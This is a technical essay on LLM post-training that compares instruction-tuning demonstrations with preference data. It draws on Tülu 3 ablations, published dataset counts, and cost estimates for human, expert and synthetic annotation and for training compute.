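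The base model affected the win rate more than the source of the preference pairs did. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs based on its own answers and 68.5% with pairs based on Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Swapping the pairs changed each model's win rate by 2.6 points, while Mistral led Llama by 23.5 points when both used the same pairs. A recipe that works well on one base model may therefore work less well on another, even with identical data.

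Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human data. People often recognise a detailed, well-informed answer more easily than they can write one, especially when they have to write thousands. Training on human preferences can therefore make a model's answers better than the human demonstrations, whereas GPT-4's preferences may add little after training on GPT-4's own answers.

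### What Tülu 3 gained from 939,344 demonstrations

Later results from Tülu 3 suggest that the second stage does more than compensate for a weak teacher. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published the data and intermediate scores for a complete recipe based on Llama 3.1. GPT-4o wrote many of the demonstrations and also rated the answers for the preference pairs, yet the 8B model still improved substantially after DPO:

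| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

GPT-4o wrote only some of the demonstrations. About 90,000 came from FLAN, and others came from volunteers or different models, so this isn't a clean test of Sharma and colleagues' explanation. Still, it would be surprising if weak demonstrations accounted for the whole improvement.

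The first stage was large partly because it covered so many skills. These figures group the published dataset counts:

| Kind of demonstration | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% |
| General conversation | 116,872 | 12.4% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge, science and tables | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Other languages | 100,000 | 10.6% |
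| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% |

Lambert and colleagues removed some of these sources one at a time and tested the SFT model again. Without the mathematics data, the GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1 and the MATH score from 31.5 to 23.5. Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, but most other scores barely changed. Removing 100,000 real conversations with chatbots cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.4% to 7.5%.

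The most striking drop was on IFEval, from 72.8 to 53.6, when the team removed the synthetic data it had generated for mathematics, coding and precise instructions. Most of that drop probably came from losing the roughly 30,000 demonstrations of precise instructions. A random sample of 1,000 from the full mixture would contain about 32 of them, which is one reason the examples in a small general set need to be chosen deliberately.

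The team also varied the total amount of data, keeping the proportions of the sources fixed. The average score was highest with the full set, and GSM8K scores improved a lot as the data grew. TruthfulQA scores fell, though they recovered from 46.8 to 56.1 when DPO followed SFT on the full set.

This is the most relevant ablation from a large general-purpose recipe, but it compares models after SFT, and DPO and RL later improved some of the same skills. We can't tell from the published comparison whether a model trained on a quarter of the demonstrations would end up well behind or catch up during those later stages.

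Lambert and colleagues say they stopped at 939,344 prompts for SFT because they had allocated other prompts to preference optimisation. The average score was still improving, so they had not found a point where SFT was complete, and the number partly reflects how they divided their prompts.

Their DPO experiments give some indication of which skills can be left to the second stage. Preference pairs designed to teach precise instruction following improved IFEval scores, but pairs made from the synthetic mathematics and coding prompts did not improve mathematics or coding. Mathematics did improve after DPO on the final mixture, so preference data can help with it, but converting a set of demonstrations into pairs isn't a reliable substitute for SFT.

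RL with verifiable rewards could partly make up for a weaker starting model. On grade-school mathematics, an SFT model reached the same reward as a stronger DPO model, but had to move further from its reference model. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better test results.

### What the published counts can tell us

Developers have used very different ratios of demonstrations to preference data. The last column shows demonstrations as a share of the two combined, excluding RL prompts.

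| Year | System | Demonstrations | Second-stage data | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | about 13,000 | 33,000 ranked prompts | 28% |
| 2023 | Llama-2-13B-Chat | over 100,000 | over 1 million preference annotations | about 9% |
| 2023 | *Zephyr* | 200,000 | 60,000 pairs | 77% |
| 2023 | Tülu 2 13B | 326,000 | 60,000 pairs | 84% |
| 2023 | Deita (Mistral) | 6,000 | 10,000 pairs | 38% |
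| 2024 | Self-rewarding Llama 2 | 4,830 | 10,906 self-made pairs | 31% |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409 pairs, then RL | 78% |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 70B | 939,344 | 334,302 pairs, then RL | 74% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | about 800,000 | RL | – |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 | over 2 million | preference pairs, then RL | – |

The Llama 2 figures come from Liu and colleagues' comparison and are both minimums, so Llama 2's share could be quite different. DeepSeek-R1's count covers its main SFT stage and leaves out the few thousand demonstrations used to start its first round of RL. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, then preference tuning, then RL for both its Think and Instruct models.

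In the open recipes with large first stages, demonstrations made up about three quarters or more of the combined data. In the budget experiments, a 25% share was often better value. But those experiments assigned a cost to every example, while Tülu 3's developers could reuse public datasets or have a language model write the answers. When demonstrations are cheap, a developer may reasonably add many that improve the model only slightly.

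The number of training examples also predicts quality poorly across different recipes. Llama-2-13B scored 6.79 on MT-Bench after training on ten thousand selected demonstrations, compared with 6.65 for Meta's chat version. Tülu 3 8B averaged 65.1 on its developers' tests and the official Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 62.9, although Bhaskar and colleagues put the official model's post-training at more than 25 million examples. Tülu 3's developers, Lambert and colleagues, used most of these tests to guide their choices, which probably helped their model. The official model scored higher on the tests they had set aside, 36.4 to 34.2.

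The choice of base model can matter more than all of this. Tülu 3 applied the same SFT data to three models of similar size. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4, and the specialised Qwen 2.5 Math 7B scored 56.4. Comparing the number of demonstrations used to train two assistants is therefore of little use unless both started from the same base model.

A fair comparison would keep the base model and the later stages fixed and change only the SFT set. Such experiments are expensive for large models, and one run per dataset size might not be enough. Three of the Tülu 3 70B SFT runs differed only in their random seed, yet their average scores ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. Unreleased data is another obstacle. In November 2024, no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released that model's post-training data.

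### Why developers still use large first stages

General-purpose assistants need more data partly because they have to learn many kinds of task. Suppose an assistant has to learn 50 kinds, and each needs between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, the range suggested earlier for a single task with a strict format. The total would be between 5,000 and 50,000, or less if demonstrations of one task also help with related tasks. Tool use adds to what the model has to learn: when to call a tool, how to write the call and what to do with the result.

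That estimate is far below a million, so breadth can't be the whole explanation. Besides preparing a model for preference optimisation, developers use SFT to teach it skills from a stronger model's demonstrations. Accuracy in subjects such as mathematics keeps improving with more examples well after the model has learned the format. A developer who cuts SFT to a few thousand examples therefore needs another way to teach those skills.

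Current practice still includes a substantial SFT stage. In *Q&A 3*, a set of course answers that cites papers from 2026, Lambert describes SFT as the foundation and RL as the stage where a model learns much more, especially on harder problems. He considers both unavoidable for now, although he thinks developers can make great models mostly with SFT.

Lambert also discusses a rule of thumb of about one million SFT prompts. He says larger models mostly need less SFT data, or get no benefit from much of it, and gives Tülu 3 405B as an example. This fits the idea that a stronger base model has less to learn, but the Tülu 3 paper doesn't test that idea directly. The paper used nearly the same recipe for the 405B model as for the smaller ones and changed mainly the RL data.

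Some newer recipes have no single first and second stage to compare. Lambert describes developers training specialist models in parallel, then combining their skills in one student through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers and learns from how the specialists would have continued them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash follows this approach. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade instead runs RL on one domain at a time after SFT, and its successor adds distillation from several specialists. When a pipeline uses distillation, the teachers may have learned from many demonstrations that the student's SFT count leaves out.

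Midtraining makes the SFT counts even harder to interpret. Lambert says it is now almost indistinguishable from SFT in some ways, because both can introduce the reasoning behaviour that RL later develops. SFT counts leave out midtraining data, just as they leave out the question-and-answer text in Qwen's pretraining. A developer should therefore find out what data the base model was trained on before copying a small SFT recipe.

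## What would a smaller instruction stage save?

A smaller instruction stage saves a lot of money if experts write the demonstrations, and almost none if a language model does. It often saves only a small share of the total compute, because online RL can use far more than SFT. Searching for a good recipe also costs money, sometimes more than the smaller stage saves.

### What one example costs

Raghavendra and colleagues give these prices per example:

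| Annotator | Demonstration | Preference judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| Human | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 |

The team paid the GPT-4o prices for its own mathematics data. The prices for human data are older. The range for demonstrations comes from a 2021 paper by Kiela and colleagues on building benchmarks, and the preference price comes from Lee and colleagues (2024), who used Google Cloud's annotation service.

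*AI Trainer Salary*, a page from Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models, puts average US pay for this work at $31 an hour in early 2026. At that rate, a dollar pays for less than two minutes of writing.

Experts cost much more. The research firm Sacra estimates that experts on Mercor earn an average of more than $85 an hour, and that contractors receive 60–70% of what customers spend. An hour of expert work therefore costs the customer about $120–140. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor pays around 30,000 people, including lawyers, doctors and financial consultants.

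These are hourly rates, so the price of an example depends on how long it takes. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write a demonstration and 10 minutes to compare two answers. At $130 an hour, the demonstration costs $65 and the comparison about $22.

Prices for short synthetic answers have changed little. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a demonstration with a 400-token prompt and a 200-token answer would cost about $0.003. A 10,000-token reasoning trace would cost about $0.10, so the cost of synthetic data is not always negligible.

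Training compute adds little to the cost for small models. Wang and colleagues estimate that it costs from $0.00002 per example for SFT on a 1B model to $0.0003 per example for DPO on an 8B model. Raghavendra and colleagues report $0.00001 per example for an 8B model, but that looks like an error, because their own inputs (one hour on a $1.75-an-hour GPU for 10,000 examples) give $0.000175.

Both estimates are for LoRA training on fairly short answers. *Olmo 3* describes SFT runs of 36 hours on 256 GPUs for its 32B model. At $2 per GPU-hour, one run costs about $18,000, or about a cent for each of the roughly 2 million demonstrations.

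### Ten thousand examples at two SFT shares

If a developer buys $N$ examples with an SFT share of $r$, the annotation cost is

$$C(r)=N\big[r\,c_S+(1-r)\,c_P\big]$$

where $c_S$ is the price of a demonstration and $c_P$ the price of a preference judgement. The next table uses 10,000 examples. The expert prices are the illustrative ones above.

| Prices (demonstration, preference) | 10% demonstrations | 75% demonstrations | Saved by the smaller share |
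|---|---|---|---|
| Human ($1.00, $0.67) | $7,030 | $9,175 | $2,145 |
| Human ($0.50, $0.67) | $6,530 | $5,425 | −$1,105 |
| GPT-4o ($0.0023, $0.0011) | $12.20 | $20.00 | $7.80 |
| Expert ($65, $22) | $263,000 | $542,500 | $279,500 |

The saving is 6,500 times the price of a demonstration minus the price of a judgement. At the bottom of the published price range for human demonstrations, a demonstration costs less than a judgement, so the smaller instruction stage costs more.

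These totals compare equal numbers of examples, which may not give equally good models. Training on 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as training on 20,000 with a 75% share, so we can compare the costs of these two datasets at similar quality. At $1.00 per SFT example and $0.67 per preference example, the smaller dataset costs about $3,760 and the larger one $18,350. At GPT-4o's prices, they cost $7 and $40.

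Nearly all of that saving comes from the surplus demonstrations, so a developer saves much more by not buying them than by replacing them with preference pairs.

### When demonstrations and preferences have different prices

Raghavendra and colleagues looked at price ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5 between demonstrations and preference judgements, using Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following. They advise buying mainly preference data after some initial SFT, and this held except when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a judgement.

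Wang and colleagues set the cost of a demonstration at 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that of a preference pair. As demonstrations became more expensive, the range of near-optimal splits between the two generally widened, in both mathematics and summarisation. They conclude that the choice of split matters less when demonstrations are more expensive.

It's easy to misread this result, because the shares here are shares of money. Suppose a developer has $10, pays $0.001 per pair and always spends half the money on demonstrations:

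| Price of a demonstration | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Demonstrations as a share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a pair | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 2 times a pair | 2,500 | 5,000 | 33% |
| 5 times a pair | 1,000 | 5,000 | 17% |
| 10 times a pair | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |

The developer's examples shift heavily towards preference pairs even though the split of the money stays the same, so the two studies are compatible. When a demonstration costs ten times as much as a preference pair, spending between 25% and 75% of the money on demonstrations makes them only 3–23% of the examples. The mixtures therefore differ less in their share of examples than in their share of money, which may be one reason why the region widened.

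Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse case, with a budget of GPU time instead of money. DPO takes two to three times as much GPU time per example as SFT, so they assumed that a demonstration uses half as much of the budget as a pair. In mathematics, the near-optimal region for the 1B Llama model shrank to a single share, even at a 10% tolerance, while for the 8B model it was 25 points wide. The best share was the same at every model size, and given the result at 1:5, it probably favours demonstrations.

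A developer should therefore choose the split more carefully when judgements are the main expense, as they could easily be if an expert has to check two long proofs before choosing between them.

### Compute by stage

InstructGPT is the usual historical comparison. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, SFT took 4.9 and the RL stage took 60. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Skipping SFT would have saved compute equal to about 0.1% of pretraining, or 7.5% of SFT and RL together.

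Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) give a much more detailed account in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, which measures the compute and energy used to develop Olmo 3. The final runs for the 32B base model, including a first round of SFT on reasoning, took 1.12 million GPU-hours. The Instruct version took another 7,128 for a second round of SFT, plus DPO and RL. At $2 per GPU-hour, those three stages together would cost about $14,000, so cutting the second round of SFT would have saved less than that.

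The Think version needed 96,561 GPU-hours for DPO and RL. Generating answers during RL took 87% of the energy used in those two stages.

RL also used most of the compute for a recent Cantonese model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for RL with verifiable rewards, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation combined. Including failed attempts, RL took 2,472 GPU-hours.

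SFT sometimes takes more compute than RL, though. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, reports about 17,205 GPU-hours for SFT and 763 for the released 40-step RL run. Halving that SFT stage would save about 11 times as much compute as dropping the RL run. By contrast, all post-training for *EngGPT2* (2026) took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours, or €8,000 at the paper's assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour.

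Replacing demonstrations with preference pairs uses more compute. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes of training took about 11 hours for SFT and 33 for DPO on one GPU. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four GPUs. If a pair takes three times as much compute as a demonstration, cutting the SFT share of 10,000 examples from 75% to 10% nearly doubles the GPU time.

### Costs outside the unit prices

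Both budget studies assume that the prompts already exist. In a specialised field, somebody has to write realistic questions, and an expert can take as long to write a good question as to answer it.

The preference prices also leave out the cost of the answers being compared. Raghavendra and colleagues' $0.0011 covered only GPT-4o's scores, because their own model wrote the answers. Buying two answers from GPT-6 Sol, each about 115 tokens long (the average in their training data), would add about $0.0023 and make a pair more expensive than a demonstration.

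A developer who generates data on their own hardware uses computing time instead. Morrison and colleagues count about 4.9 million GPU-hours for generating Olmo 3's synthetic data and filtering its RL prompts. Those hours were on less powerful chips than the training hours, so we can't compare the two directly.

The classic method also needs a reward model, which takes very little compute to train. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training InstructGPT's reward model took 2.4 quintillion operations, or about 0.03 petaflop/s-days. That estimate counts one sequence per prompt, but labellers ranked four to nine answers to each, so the real figure was probably several times higher. It would still be far less compute than SFT used. Collecting the human rankings surely cost more than training the reward model.

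Online RL also requires time to generate answers. During the second RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, this took 81% of the time per step for the 8B model and 87% for the larger one. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and delayed the rest. A model with too little SFT may not have learned when to stop, so cutting SFT too far could make RL slower.

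### The search for a recipe

Most of the compute in a modern project goes into development, which includes failed runs and tests of different settings. Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, excluding data generation, to development. The share was above 91% for every post-training stage and reached 97% for DPO, or about 33 GPU-hours of development for each GPU-hour of the final runs.

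A smaller SFT set makes each of those experiments cheaper. Olmo 3's developers tried four SFT learning rates, which took 36,864 GPU-hours in total, or about $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. With half the data, the same test would cost about half as much. For a large model, the saving on experiments is probably bigger than the saving on the final run.

But a developer also has to find out how small the set can be. Since SFT scores can be misleading, a proper test has to include the second stage. Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU-hours to study how SFT affects later RL. Each RL run took up to five days on eight GPUs, and they ran at least four for each data recipe. Testing one recipe with four five-day runs would take about 3,800 GPU-hours, or €7,700 at EngGPT2's price.

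Using fewer demonstrations does not reduce the work of tuning DPO's own settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,510 GPU-hours for its experiments on a 4B model. For its 0.6B model, evaluation took 410 hours and training took 234.

Wang and colleagues' small-model sweep uses only about $2.10 of computing for a budget of 10,000 examples, but it needs twice the budgeted data. At $1.00 and $0.67 per example, that data would cost $16,700, at least $7,500 more than either split in the worked example. Choosing the cheaper split saves only $2,145. With new human data, it would make more sense to buy demonstrations in batches and stop when the final model no longer improves.

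### Where the saving matters

Synthetic data is so cheap that a developer has little financial reason to accept a weaker model by using less of it. Ten thousand short demonstrations cost $23 at GPT-4o's 2025 price. There is more reason to cut examples when they contain long reasoning traces or the model being trained is large, but even then an extra thousand cost little.

A few thousand unnecessary expert demonstrations, by contrast, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a smaller instruction stage doesn't remove the need for experts to judge answers. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) describes companies that hire lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. At one of them, Handshake, annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

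The saving could also be large for a new language or a specialised field, where existing models may be too unreliable to write the demonstrations. But a base model is also least likely to give good answers already in these cases, so it may need more demonstrations than for English conversation. The budget experiments used only familiar tasks, so they don't show how many it would need. A trial batch of 300 expert demonstrations could help find out before anyone pays for thousands, at a modest cost of $19,500, or $65 each.
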